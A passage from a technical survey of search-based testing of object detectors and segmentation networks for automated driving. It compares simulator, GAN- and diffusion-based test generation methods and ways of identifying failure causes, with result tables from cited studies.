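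Ben Abdessalem and colleagues trained the surrogates on 1,000 simulated scenes, or about 33 hours of simulation at two minutes each, which the time limit does not include. The surrogates save 2.1 simulations per generation, and a run has nine or ten generations, so it takes about 50 runs to save as many simulations as the training used. The networks also had a fairly easy task, because the car and the pedestrian both moved at constant speed on a straight road, and the shortest distance between them can be worked out with geometry. A detector's confidence in fog would probably be harder to predict.

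*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) saves time in another way, by using two simulators, a realistic one and a faster one that supplies the true positions of objects and simplifies the car's movement. A classifier predicts whether both would give the same test result for a scene. If it predicts agreement with high confidence, the faster simulator runs the scene, and otherwise the realistic one does. The table gives the average number of failures per run confirmed in the realistic simulator when every method had the same amount of time.

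| Scenario | Cheap simulator only | Realistic simulator only | Surrogate model | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 16.7 | 76.2 | 164.0 | 246.8 |
| Car cutting in | 0 | 128.7 | 87.7 | 177.3 |
| Lane change on a motorway | 6.2 | 16.2 | 36.5 | 43.8 |

SimFusion found on average 2.1 times as many failures as the realistic simulator alone and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate method. When a car cut in, the surrogate method did worse than using no surrogate. Much of SimFusion's benefit seems to come from mixing two simulators. Sorokin and colleagues also tried replacing the classifier's choice with a random one, and the version with the classifier beat the random version by only 17% for one driving system and 22% for the other.

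The less realistic simulator cannot reproduce a detector's failure to detect a pedestrian, because it gives the driving software the pedestrian's position. In the crossing scenario, where the realistic version detects obstacles with a laser scanner, Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of scenes that had passed in the less realistic simulator. One in five failed in the realistic one, and the search had missed these failures.

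## Searching with images made by generative models

A failure on a simulated image may be caused by the simulator rather than the detector. Photographs lack a driving simulator's smooth asphalt and repeated trees, so a detector trained on photographs may miss a simulated pedestrian that it would find in a photograph of the same scene. It may also find a simulated pedestrian that it would miss in a photograph, because the simulated street may lack the clutter that makes the detector fail on a real one.

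This difference is known as the simulation-to-real gap, or reality gap. The review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) attributes it to differences in object appearance, background, sensor and scene composition. One measurable part of the gap is that synthetic images vary less than photographs in their finest detail, probably because their textures are more uniform.

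Simulated tests can still be informative. The review describes work in which simulation reproduced many of the trends found in real tests. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024), which enumerates generated scenes, hid one car behind another to different degrees and found a rank correlation of 0.91 between the effects on synthetic and real images. However, errors in how a simulator draws objects affect a trend over many images less than they affect a search, which picks out the worst images one by one. If the simulator draws one kind of van badly, the search will tend to keep selecting images of that van.

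### Turning simulator output into a photograph

Image-to-image translation redraws the simulator's output in the style of a photograph to narrow the gap between simulated and real images. One common tool is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which pairs a generator that produces images with a discriminator that is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. Training the two against each other makes the generator's images more realistic.

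Pix2PixHD, one such GAN, learns from pairs of images. For street scenes, the pairs can come from Cityscapes, a collection of photographs from 50 European cities. Each photograph comes with a map that gives the class of every pixel (road, car, building and so on), and Pix2PixHD learns to turn the map into the photograph. A simulator can produce such a map for any scene it draws. Pix2PixHD then generates a matching image of a European street from the map, without using the simulator's own picture.

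CycleGAN learns from a set of simulator images and a set of photographs, which don't have to be matched in pairs. Training penalises any difference between an original image and the result of translating it into the other style and back.

Testers who use either network with the simulator's labels assume that the labels are still correct for the translated image. If the map has a car on the left, the oracle requires the detector to find one there, so the generated image has to show one there too. Pix2PixHD makes this more likely because it starts from the map itself, but it can still generate a car that nobody would recognise.

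### DESIGNATE: searching through the translated images

In *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, Attaoui, Pastore and Briand present DESIGNATE, a tool that combines image translation with search. They tested one network on street scenes and another on images of the surface of Mars, the latter as part of a project with the European Space Agency. They describe the Mars task as object detection, but both networks are versions of DeepLabV3, a segmentation model, so the results concern pixel labels rather than bounding boxes.

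1. The algorithm proposes a position and orientation for the car or rover.
2. The simulator produces the class map for the view from there, and Pix2PixHD turns it into a realistic image.
3. The network under test segments the image. The first objective is its accuracy, measured on streets by the IoU between predicted and true car pixels and on Mars by the mean IoU over all classes.
4. The second objective is similarity to earlier finds. A separate network, ResNet50, turns each image into a list of features, and the program measures the distance *d* to the nearest image in an archive. The score is 1/(1 + *d*), or 2 if *d* is below a threshold.
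5. The archive accepts an image that is far enough from all the others. An image that is too close to an archived one replaces it only if the network does worse on the new image.
6. NSGA-II minimises both objectives over 100 generations of 12 candidates each.

Comparing features instead of pixels matters because a slight turn of the car shifts every pixel while the scene stays the same.

The program discards street images that contain no cars, those in which cars fill 40% or more of the pixels, and those taken from off the road. It also tries to discard bad translations. The network normally does better on the painted image than on the simulator's picture of the same scene, so if its IoU is more than 0.1 lower on the painted image, the program assumes that the translation removed a car and discards the image. This rule also discards any genuine failure that appears only when the scene looks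 realistic.

The comparison included versions of DESIGNATE without translation and without the similarity objective, and random scenes with translation. It also included two existing tools: DeepJanus, which looks for pairs of similar scenes where the network handles only one correctly, and TACTIC, which uses a GAN to change the weather in real photographs. The researchers ran each method ten times, then retrained the networks on the images it had found and tested them on real photographs. In the table, low scores on the generated images mean the search was effective, and high scores after retraining mean the images were useful.

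| Method | Streets: median IoU on generated images | Mars: median IoU on generated images | Streets: median IoU on photographs after retraining | Mars: median IoU on photographs after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DESIGNATE | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Without similarity objective | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Without translation | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Random scenes, translated | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
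| DeepJanus, without translation | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| TACTIC | 0.82 | not tested | 0.84 | not tested |
| More training on the old data | – | – | 0.84 | 0.47 |

Before retraining, the medians on photographs were 0.82 for streets and 0.44 for Mars.

In the Mars experiments, the search without translation found the images on which the network did worst. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand attribute this to their crude Mars simulator, whose images look so artificial that this alone makes the network fail. The retraining results support this explanation, because these images helped less than randomly chosen translated ones. The network's low score on generated images is therefore a poor measure of the search's success unless the images are realistic.

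On streets, translation seems to have helped the search. In at least a quarter of the images DESIGNATE archived, the network labeled no car pixels correctly, which gives an IoU of 0. Under the rule against bad translations, such an image can enter the archive only if the network scored at most 0.1 on the simulator's picture of the same scene. The archive held 721 images on average, so at least about 180 came from such scenes. A search on the simulator's pictures could have found the same scenes, but at most about 60 of the 1,190 images it returned scored below 0.21. Something other than realism probably contributed to the difference.

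The retraining gains are easier to interpret because the test images were real. On street images, DESIGNATE raised the median by 0.08, and dropping either translation or the similarity objective cut the gain to 0.04. The worst cases improved most, with the 5th percentile rising from 0 to 0.34. On Mars images, the median rose by 0.09 but the mean by only 0.04, and the upper quartile fell from 0.77 to 0.69, so the network got worse on some images it had handled well. More training on the old data had the same side effect.

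### ORBIT: searching without labels

DESIGNATE needs a simulator that produces class maps. Many simulators don't produce these maps, including PANGU, which the European Space Agency uses to render planets and asteroids. Attaoui and Pastore (2025), in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, adapted DESIGNATE to such simulators and called the result ORBIT. ORBIT uses CycleGAN, which works directly from the simulator's picture, and replaces the accuracy objective with one of four scores that need no labels.

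| Score | What the program computes | Median IoU on generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping | Agreement between the mirrored prediction for an image and the prediction for the mirrored image | 0.44 |
| Noise | Agreement between the predictions before and after adding random noise | 0.48 |
| Surprise | Distance between the network's internal activations and those on training images | 0.50 |
| Dropout | Variation between five predictions, each made with some neurons switched off at random | 0.63 |
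| DESIGNATE | Accuracy according to the labels | 0.50 |
| Random scenes | None | 0.64 |

The search minimises its scores, but high values of surprise and dropout variation indicate a problem, so these two scores must be inverted first. The published formulas omit this step.

Flipping, a metamorphic relation, did slightly better than true labels at finding images the network handles badly. Attaoui and Pastore suggest that it beats dropout because a broken relation means at least one of the two predictions is wrong, whereas an uncertain prediction may be right. Flipping requires a network that can handle mirrored images. Theirs had not been trained on any, so they trained it for another 20 epochs with half the images mirrored. Like other metamorphic tests, flipping misses errors that occur in both versions of an image.

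The table covers only the scores. To measure the true IoU, the researchers used their own Mars simulator, which supplies labels, and translated its maps with Pix2PixHD. They couldn't do this with CycleGAN, because its images might not match the labels. Instead, they checked that the search reached similar scores with either GAN (for flipping, a median of 0.47 with CycleGAN and 0.48 with Pix2PixHD) and covered nearly the same groups of scenes. This is indirect evidence that ORBIT finds real failures when no labels exist.

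Retraining gives a better indication. With CycleGAN and flipping, the median on real Mars images reached 0.51, compared with 0.49 for random scenes and 0.53 for DESIGNATE. Engineers would have to label an archive by hand before retraining on it, and the archives held between 649 and 865 images on average. For engineers who only want to know where the network fails, Attaoui and Pastore suggest grouping similar images and inspecting about five from each group.

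One could compute the same scores for a detector, for instance by comparing mirrored boxes, but the only network in this study is the Mars segmentation model.

### Searching inside a generative model

A generative model can also replace the simulator. It turns a latent vector, a list of numbers, into an image, and the search varies the vector. The tester doesn't have to build 3D scenes or decide in advance which factors, such as fog and distance, matter. However, the images come without the labels a simulator provides, because no number in the vector has a fixed meaning such as "pedestrian".

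A small change to a generative model's input vector can change what the image shows. Suppose vector *a* produces a handwritten 4 and vector *b* a 9. The vector halfway between them, 0.5*a* + 0.5*b*, may produce a shape that people could read as either. A search for images that lower a classifier's confidence in the 4 will move towards such shapes, where lower confidence is correct. In a street scene, the same search could turn a cyclist into part of a hedge and record a missed detection, even though the image no longer shows a cyclist.

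One remedy is to pull each vector *w* towards the average vector *w̄*:

*w*′ = *w̄* + *ψ*(*w* − *w̄*)

At *ψ* = 1 the vector doesn't change, and at *ψ* = 0.6 it moves 40% of the way to the average. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) tried this on image classifiers in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*. For handwritten digits, human reviewers accepted 44% of the screened images at *ψ* = 1 and 80% at *ψ* = 0.6, though each percentage is based on only 25 images. The average perceptual difference between accepted images fell from 0.194 to 0.152, so the images became more realistic but less varied.

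Another remedy is to give the label to the generator as a separate input and search only over its other inputs. Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025) did this with a conditional variational autoencoder in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*. Its encoder compresses an image into a short vector, and its decoder rebuilds an image from a vector and a class label. They trained it on German traffic signs, using a vector of 16 numbers for properties such as size and brightness. They tested classifiers, which receive a picture of a single sign and don't have to find it.

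The search starts from a random vector and takes 20 steps. At each step, it uses the classifier's gradients to find whether raising or lowering each number in the vector increases the classifier's error, and moves the number by 0.05 in that direction. No number may end up more than 0.5 from its starting value. If a number starts at 0.30 and the error keeps growing as it rises, it reaches 0.80 after ten steps and stays there. The method needs access to the classifier's internals, but it is fast, generating 86,000 images in about seven minutes.

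A simple sign classifier failed on 7.8% of images generated from random vectors, and the search raised this rate to 75.9%. For a more accurate classifier, the rate rose from 1.7% to 44.2%. The search succeeded on 99.9% of "bicycles crossing" signs but only 2.6% of "no entry" signs, whose shape and colours are distinctive.

These rates depend heavily on how far the vectors can be from the centre of the latent space. Even without a search, the simple classifier's failure rate rose from 0% at the centre to 33% when the vectors' values could range up to two standard deviations from it. Speth and colleagues note that distant vectors can produce unrealistic images. Their research questions cover failure rates, parameters and planted faults, but not whether a person can still read the signs.

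A test with a planted fault gives better evidence that the method finds real weaknesses. Speth and colleagues trained a classifier on data in which the images that were bright around the edges, about 10% of the training set, had wrong labels. They grouped the resulting failures by their latent vectors. One large group of 385 images lay at a distance of 0.41 from the planted fault, while every group for the original classifier was more than 1.09 away. However, the method can find only faults triggered by images that the autoencoder can generate. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the autoencoder produced only blurred images, so the researchers could not test a classifier. Street scenes would be even harder to generate because each picture contains many objects.

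### Steering a diffusion model

Diffusion models can generate such scenes. During training, a program adds random noise to an image in many steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to undo the steps. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. A user can steer the result with a text prompt or with ControlNet, an additional network that makes the image follow a given layout, such as a class map of a street. Neither steers the image towards scenes where the detector fails, so a tester also needs feedback from the detector.

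In *AUTHENTICATION*, Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) applied this feedback only to the background. They cut a vehicle out of a photograph, kept its pixels unchanged and had Stable Diffusion repaint everything else to match a prompt such as fog, snow or glaring sun. At each step, the program adjusted the noise in the direction that increased an object detector's error. This keeps the vehicle from turning into something else, but it also keeps the vehicle's original lighting, so a car in a night scene may still look sunlit. In a foggy scene, no fog appears between the vehicle and the camera.

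The detector missed the object, mislabelled it or reported objects that were not there in 6.58% of the images. This percentage matches 5 failures in 76 images, and the researchers compared 76 car images with the original. Failing images did not differ significantly from the others in similarity to the original, which the researchers took as support for the failing images' realism. If only about five images failed, the comparison had little chance of detecting a difference. Similarity to the original is also a poor measure of realism when the aim is to replace the background.

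Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, present HyNeA, which steers the whole image. It works as follows:

1. A diffusion model generates a street scene from noise, a prompt and a class map. The program checks that the detector finds an object of the chosen class in it.
2. HyNeA copies part of the diffusion model. The original stays fixed, and the copy, which receives the detector's output as a signal, can modify each denoising step.
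3. The program scores the finished image by adding its pixel-level distance from the first image to a term that is low when the detector's five most confident detections have the desired wrong class.
4. It traces this score back through all the denoising steps, adjusts the weights of the copy and generates the image again, until the detector's answer changes.

The researchers used YOLOv8 as the detector and compared HyNeA with GIFTbench, the diffusion-based generator from *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*. GIFTbench uses a genetic algorithm to recombine latent vectors, add noise to them and select the best. Each method produced 50 street images.

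| Average result | HyNeA | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top five detections whose class changed | 100% | 72% |
| Detector evaluations per image | 5.7 | 232 |
| Time per image | 113 seconds | 175 seconds |
| Structural similarity to the first image (1 = identical) | 0.74 | 0.61 |

HyNeA needs few evaluations because it uses gradients to determine which way to change the image, while the genetic algorithm relies on trial and error. Each HyNeA evaluation takes much longer, however, so the method saves only about a third of the time. It also requires access to the detector's internals.

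Weissl and colleagues compare the detector's new output with its own first output, not with labelled boxes, so the 100% is not a rate of missed or misclassified objects in the sense used in earlier sections. The score ignores the position of the boxes, so the search isn't guided towards misplaced ones. If the program takes the top five detections before non-maximum suppression, they may all be boxes on the same car. More seriously, the search could succeed by removing the object. The pixel-level distance discourages large changes, but erasing a distant pedestrian changes very few pixels.

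### Real failures and artefacts of the generator

Only people can settle whether a generated image still contains the object. Weissl and colleagues had about 20 assessors rate images of single objects, such as sharks and pizzas, but these were generated to fool classifiers rather than object detectors.

| Method | Original label preserved | Realism (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 79% | 0.75 |
| GIFTbench | 46% | 0.44 |
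| Mimicry (a GAN-based search) | 29% | 0.39 |

HyNeA was clearly better, although each assessor saw only two GIFTbench images. About a fifth of the judgements on HyNeA's images did not confirm the original label, while its reported failure rate for these classifiers was 100%. For the street images, which no one rated, Weissl and colleagues used an automatic score called FID. It had correlated closely with the human realism ratings (0.82) when they varied HyNeA's settings. FID compares whole sets of images, so it can't show whether a single image is missing its car.

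*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* used a larger panel of 364 people, with two assessors for each image. Each assessor chose the image's class or marked the image as invalid. This is a stricter check than asking whether a named object is present, because assessors aren't told which class to expect.

Several apparent failures were artefacts of image generation. When TACTIC turned street photographs into rainy or snowy daytime scenes, the segmentation model's median IoU for cars was 10%, compared with 80% to 90% for sunny, night and snowy night scenes. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand inspected the images and found no visible cars in the rainy and snowy daytime scenes. They also found that Pix2PixHD made distant cars disappear, because its training photographs contained none that small. According to Weissl and colleagues, GIFTbench mostly degraded the whole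 street image until YOLOv8 could no longer work reliably.

As detectors improve, artefacts will probably make up a larger share of the failures the search reports. Riccio and Tonella cite an earlier study of theirs in which people judged failure-inducing images invalid more often when the network under test was of high quality. A good network has fewer genuine failures to find, so the search returns images that lower the score in other ways.

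Retraining can indirectly check whether generated images are realistic. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand argue that their network, retrained on DESIGNATE's images, would have improved little on real photographs if those images had been unrealistic. This is evidence that the images are realistic as a group, but it doesn't confirm that any single failure would also occur in a real photograph. To confirm one, a tester can rebuild the scene and photograph it, as Sorokin and Friedl did with scenes inside a car. Rebuilding is practical for a scene with a child seat and a suitcase, but much harder for a busy junction in the snow.

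## What must be known about failure causes in advance, and what can be learned afterwards

To rebuild a failing scene and photograph it, a tester has to know which parts of the scene matter. A search returns an image or the parameters that generated it, but neither shows whether the detector missed a cyclist because of the fog, the cyclist's dark coat or the van in the background. How much the tester can learn afterwards depends partly on what they had to specify before the search.

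### What each search takes for granted

A search varies some things and holds everything else fixed, so anyone setting one up has to guess where failures come from. The guess can be as weak as a limit on pixel noise or as detailed as a simulator's list of parameters and ranges.

| Search | What the tester supplies | What comes back with a failure | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on pixels (EvoAttack, TM-EVO) | Photographs, limits on the noise | An altered photograph | Objects, poses or weather not in the photographs |
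| Patch of colour (PROBE) | Labelled photographs, bounds for seven numbers | The patch's position, size and colour | Changes away from the objects |
| Corruptions (Otte and colleagues, TESTNAV) | Labelled photographs, a list of corruptions, limits on their strength | The corruptions and their strengths | A new arrangement of objects |
| Simulated scenes (Dreossi and colleagues, MARTENS) | Parameters, ranges, object models, rules for valid scenes | A value for each parameter | Anything the simulator keeps fixed |
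| Generator with prompts (AUTHENTICATION) | Photographs of objects, a list of conditions, a generator that can draw them | An image and its prompt | Conditions that nobody listed |
| Latent vectors of a generator (Speth and colleagues) | A generator trained on suitable images, class labels | An image and a vector whose numbers have no fixed meaning | Anything the generator cannot draw |

Rules for valid scenes also exclude possible causes of failure. *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors* (Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2019) describes scenes in the language Scenic and renders them in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. In one of its programs, a car intrudes on a striped traffic island. The program requires the whole car to be in view, 5 to 20 metres away, and picks a time of day between 6:00 and 18:00. It therefore can't produce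 a car cut off by the edge of the picture, or any car at midnight.

### A cause outside the search space

Suppose a detector misses cyclists more than 20 metres away whenever an orange car stands behind them. A tester varies the cyclist's distance (5 to 50 metres) and the brightness of the scene, but the simulator always draws the car behind the cyclist in grey. The detector passes every test. No search algorithm could find the failure, even by testing every combination of distance and brightness, because no image contains an orange car. VerifAI found its failure involving an orange car because it varied the car's colour.

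The results are more confusing if the simulator picks one of ten colours at random and doesn't record it. About one in ten scenes beyond 20 metres then fails, at every level of brightness, and no closer scene fails. The tester will probably conclude that the detector has trouble with distance. The only evidence against this is that scenes with the same distance and brightness can fail on one run and pass on the next.

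Kim and colleagues found a real case of this in their scenes of one car hiding another at a junction. The game added pedestrians close to the camera, although the program did not specify any, and the detector often labelled them as cars. The game supplied no data about these pedestrians, so no explanation based on the recorded features could include them. Kim and colleagues suspect this is why their explanation method that did best in the other three scenarios fell behind in this one.

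### Where the lists come from

Standards are one source of possible failure causes. Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues (2023), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite*, built triggering conditions into a commercial tool for testing driving functions. They mention an annex of ISO 21448 and a taxonomy from the British Standards Institution as starting points, and they use a model that sorts a scene into six layers, from the road network and roadside structures to moving objects, weather and digital signals.

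The tester must express a condition from such a list in numbers before testing it. Following the British taxonomy, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues define heavy snow as visibility of at most 500 metres. A finer version adds an illuminance of 1 to 2,000 lux and multiplies the road's friction by 0.8. Night means less than 1 lux. For heavy snow at night, where the two light levels conflict, the tool applies the stricter one. The tester then compares results with and without the condition to see whether performance drops. These numbers describe visibility but not how snow on a pedestrian's coat changes her outline, so a detector could pass the test and still fail to detect her.

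The simulator also limits the list. Kim and colleagues could vary only what the game lets its users control: 14 types of weather, the time, 14 car models, and each car's colour, direction and position. Experts can add what the standards and the simulator leave out, but their knowledge has gaps too. *Transferring Interactive Search-Based Software Testing to Industry* (2018), which deals with ordinary software, warns that a search may miss kinds of bug that neither the specialists nor the bug databases mention. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues consider the number of triggering conditions in the real world infinite and say nobody can cover them by hand.

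### Testing a list of 21 factors against data

A tester with a list of possible failure causes can at least check which of them matter. *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors* (Smajić, 2022), a master's thesis written in cooperation with Volkswagen, did this for 21 factors, 17 from the literature and four new ones. It covers six detectors and two datasets: a synthetic one with 145,518 test images, and CityPersons, with 500 test photographs of German streets. It counts only pedestrians who are within 50 metres and not largely hidden by a nearer pedestrian.

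For each factor, Smajić plotted the detectors' performance against the factor's value and showed on the same graph how often each value occurred in the training data. Smajić measured performance by recall for properties of a pedestrian, such as occlusion, and by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for properties of the whole image, such as fog. A factor counted as limiting if performance fell at certain values and a shortage of training data did not explain the fall. Smajić judged this from the graphs, without a statistical test.

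Sixteen of the 21 factors passed. The table gives Smajić's ratings for a selection.

| Factor | What it measures | Effect, synthetic images | Effect, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Variety of grey values inside the pedestrian's box | High | High |
| Occlusion | Hidden share of the pedestrian | High | High |
| Boundary edge strength | Sharpness of the pedestrian's outline | High | High |
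| Aspect ratio | Width of the box divided by its height | High | High |
| Fog | Intensity set in the simulator | High | Not recorded |
| Distance | Metres from the camera | Medium | Medium |
| Crowdedness | Overlap with other pedestrians | Medium | None |
| Sky | Clear, partly or fully clouded | Low | Not recorded |
| Brightness | Mean grey value of the image | None | None |

Entropy here is

*H* = −Σ *Pₖ* log₂ *Pₖ*,

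where *Pₖ* is the share of the box's pixels that have grey value *k*. A uniformly grey box has an entropy of 0, a box that is half black and half white has 1, and the maximum, with all 256 grey values equally common, is 8. Low entropy typically means that the pedestrian and the background are both smooth and similar in tone.

The evidence is strongest for boundary edge strength. Smajić reports a 50% drop in performance at the lowest values on both datasets, although pedestrians with such weak edges were common in the training data. The evidence for aspect ratio is weaker because most boxes in both datasets have nearly the same shape, and Smajić concedes that having too few examples of other shapes explains at least part of the drop. By the thesis's own definition, this should count against aspect ratio as a factor. Smajić rejected lens flare because too few training images contained it, even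 though performance fell at three of the four recorded values.

The correlation between sky type and performance does not establish that sky type causes the difference. Performance was lowest under a clear sky, although this might seem the easiest condition and training images with clear skies were plentiful. Smajić suspects that some other factor varies with the sky. Low sun and hard shadows could be such factors. Several factors on the list also overlap, since a pedestrian who is farther away has a smaller box and fewer visible pixels.

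Recall fell by 10% to 20% for pedestrians cut off at the edge of the picture, but the traffic-island program excludes such objects. A tester can set fog and occlusion in a simulator, but can measure entropy and outline sharpness only once the image exists. A search can reach low values of these two measures by varying clothes and backgrounds, but the tester won't recognise them as the common cause of the failures unless the program computes them for every image.

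### Asking experts about the scenes a list does not explain

*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to find failure causes missing from a list. The work, done at Bosch, concerns lidar, which measures distances with laser light, rather than camera images. It uses recorded drives instead of a search, but the procedure would work on any collection of labelled test results.

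The list takes the form of a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence which, with a table of probabilities for each variable. In the starting network, whether an object is missed depends on how much of it other objects hide, whether it extends beyond the sensor's view, and reflections. Reflections depend on the road surface and the light, which both depend on the weather.

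1. Two experts draw the network.
2. The program estimates the probabilities from 80% of the data by counting. If the system missed 2 of every 100 objects with a certain combination of conditions, the probability of a miss is 0.02.
3. For each object in the remaining 20%, it looks up the probability of what actually happened and calculates how often an outcome this improbable, or more so, occurred in the training data. This share is the *p*-value.
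4. It flags a scene if more than 5% of the objects in it have a *p*-value below 0.05.
5. The experts look at the flagged scenes and name conditions that the network lacks.
6. The program adds a named condition to the network and repeats the test. If it now flags fewer scenes, the condition helps to explain the misses.

For example, suppose the system misses an easy, fully visible object, and only 3% of the training data had an outcome this improbable. The *p*-value is then 0.03. In a scene with 20 objects, one such outcome is exactly 5% of the objects, which is not enough to flag the scene, but two would be.

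On average, the program flagged 3.68% of the test scenes, few enough for people to inspect. The experts examined 62 scenes flagged for missed objects and named a new condition in 33. They mentioned traffic density and vehicle dimensions 20 times each, and cars loaded on a trailer five times. In eight cases they blamed wrong labels.

Adee and colleagues retested three of the suggestions for missed objects:

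| Added condition | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Driving context (motorway or town) | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle activity (such as parked or moving) | +29.0% | Rejected |

The increase for vehicle activity shows that adding a condition doesn't automatically make the network fit better. The result for driving context is not very informative, since the data contained 199,645 points from motorways and only 863 from towns. The three conditions did not include vehicle dimensions, which the experts had named as often as traffic density.

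Adding traffic density also halved the number of scenes flagged for unexpected occlusion. Dense traffic may therefore both hide objects and cause misses in some other way. If so, the original network overestimated the effect of occlusion. Adee and colleagues concede that another, unnamed variable could influence traffic density itself, and that they can't show that the list is ever complete. The experts suggested no cause for almost half of the 62 scenes. Those misses may be due to chance or to causes that nobody recognised.

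### From failing scenes to rules

When every test scene comes with a list of values, a program can look for the values that failures have in common. Kim and colleagues did this for SqueezeDet, the driving detector that Dreossi and colleagues also tested. For each of four scenarios, they drew 950 scenes at random, rendered them and marked each image as correct if the detector's F1 score on it was above 0.8. This oracle is rough because an image can count as correct even when the detector misses a car. In a scene with four cars, a detector that misses one and makes no other mistake has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 score of 0.86.

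Kim and colleagues extracted rules with two methods. A decision tree splits the scenes repeatedly, each time by a single feature, such as whether a car is closer than 11 metres, until most scenes in each group have the same result. The other method, anchors, starts from one scene and looks for a few conditions that are enough to keep the result the same when everything else changes. Anchors needs far more test runs than the simulator could supply, so they ran it on a statistical model they had trained to predict the detector's result from the scene's features.

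They then tested the rules on scenes that had not been used to extract them. They added each failure rule to the Scenic program and generated 500 new images. All figures are percentages of images.

| Scenario | Correct before | Correct with success rule | Incorrect before | Incorrect with failure rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a traffic island | 65.3 | 89.4 | 34.7 | 87.2 |
| One car hiding another at a junction | 72.3 | 82.3 | 27.7 | 44.9 |
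| Three cars merging, sun in front | 61.7 | 79.4 | 38.3 | 83.4 |
| One car cutting in, another over the centre line | 89.6 | 96.2 | 10.4 | 57.3 |

Each figure obtained with a rule is the best of four variants, so it slightly overstates how well the method works. But the rise from 34.7% to 87.2% can't be an accident of the original sample, because it was measured on new images.

Some failure rules explain more than others. On the traffic island, the detector failed when the car was a Pranger model less than 8.84 metres away. This is surprising, because one would expect nearer cars to be easier to detect, and it gives developers a specific condition to investigate. In the merging scenario, the failure rule includes neutral weather and a time before 8:00. These conditions are consistent with glare, since Kim and colleagues chose a place where the sun rises in front of the camera, but the rule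 also includes one car's direction and the amount of red in another car's paint.

The failure rule for the last scenario specifies three car models in three positions and limits three colour values. If the program picks each of the 14 models equally often, only one scene in 2,744 has those three models in those positions, before counting the colour limits. The rule predicts failures, but it covers a tiny part of the space and it's hard to identify an insufficiency from it. Kim and colleagues found that failure rules generally missed most failures, and in some cases missed all of those in the test set.

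They also tried to improve the rules by grouping images according to which neurons in the network were active. This gave the best success rule in all four scenarios but the best failure rule in only one. Failures were too varied for a single pattern of activity to capture many of them.

### Separating a cause from a correlate

A rule or a graph can wrongly show an attribute as the cause of a failure when it only tends to occur with the real cause. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of a weakness that seems to belong to one attribute but arises from location, contrast and occlusion together. In its test, a simulator moved one pedestrian around a street while everything else stayed the same. The segmentation model generally did better when the pedestrian was closer, but positions at equal distances to the left and right gave different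 results, so distance couldn't be the only influence.

Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, developed a way to estimate, without new images, how well the network would have done on the same kind of pedestrian in the same circumstances if only the suspected attribute had been different. They trained a segmentation model on scenes from the CARLA simulator and recorded its IoU on 24,424 pedestrians. CARLA picks its pedestrians from a numbered set of 3D figures, and the network did worst on figures 9 and 23.

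For two groups of pedestrians *X* and *Y*, the check compares two numbers:

ordinary difference = mean IoU of *X* − mean IoU of *Y*

matched difference = mean of (IoU of *x* − IoU of its match *y*) over all matched pairs

The program pairs each pedestrian in the smaller group with the one in the other group that is most similar in distance, visible share, number of pixels, box size and horizontal position. It discards pairs that are still too different. If the figure itself is the cause, the difference should remain after matching.

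| Compared with | Figure 9, ordinary | Figure 9, matched | Figure 23, ordinary | Figure 23, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| Figure 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| Figure 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| Figure 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

For figure 9 the difference nearly disappears, so the network did badly on it mainly because it happened to appear in difficult circumstances. Figures that did well overall also did worse in those circumstances. Pedestrians drawn with figure 4, for example, had a mean IoU of only 0.41 if they matched a pedestrian drawn with figure 9, and 0.60 otherwise. Adding more training images of figure 9 would probably be a waste of effort.

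For figure 23 the difference grows, which suggests that the figure itself is the cause. But the training data contained only half as many examples of figure 23 as of figure 26, on which the network performed best. The network may have trouble with the figure's appearance, or it may have seen the figure too rarely. More examples could help in either case, and Gannamaneni and colleagues conclude no more than that.

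The check can match only on recorded attributes. If figure 23 wore a coat the colour of CARLA's walls, and nobody had recorded contrast, the check would still attribute the failures to the figure rather than to the low contrast. Gannamaneni and colleagues also left out pedestrians whom the network missed (an IoU of 0), and for a detector these are the most important failures. A tester who has a simulator and only a handful of failures can test the cause more directly by replacing the figure in the failing scene and keeping everything else the same. Gannamaneni and colleagues preferred matching because generating new images for thousands of pedestrians would take too much computation.

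### Changing one generated feature at a time

Matching and rules both start from a list of attributes. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents DETECT, which works without one. It uses StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network in which 9,088 numbers, called channels, control the image. Some channels affect shape or pose, others affect texture or light, and many change only one recognisable feature.

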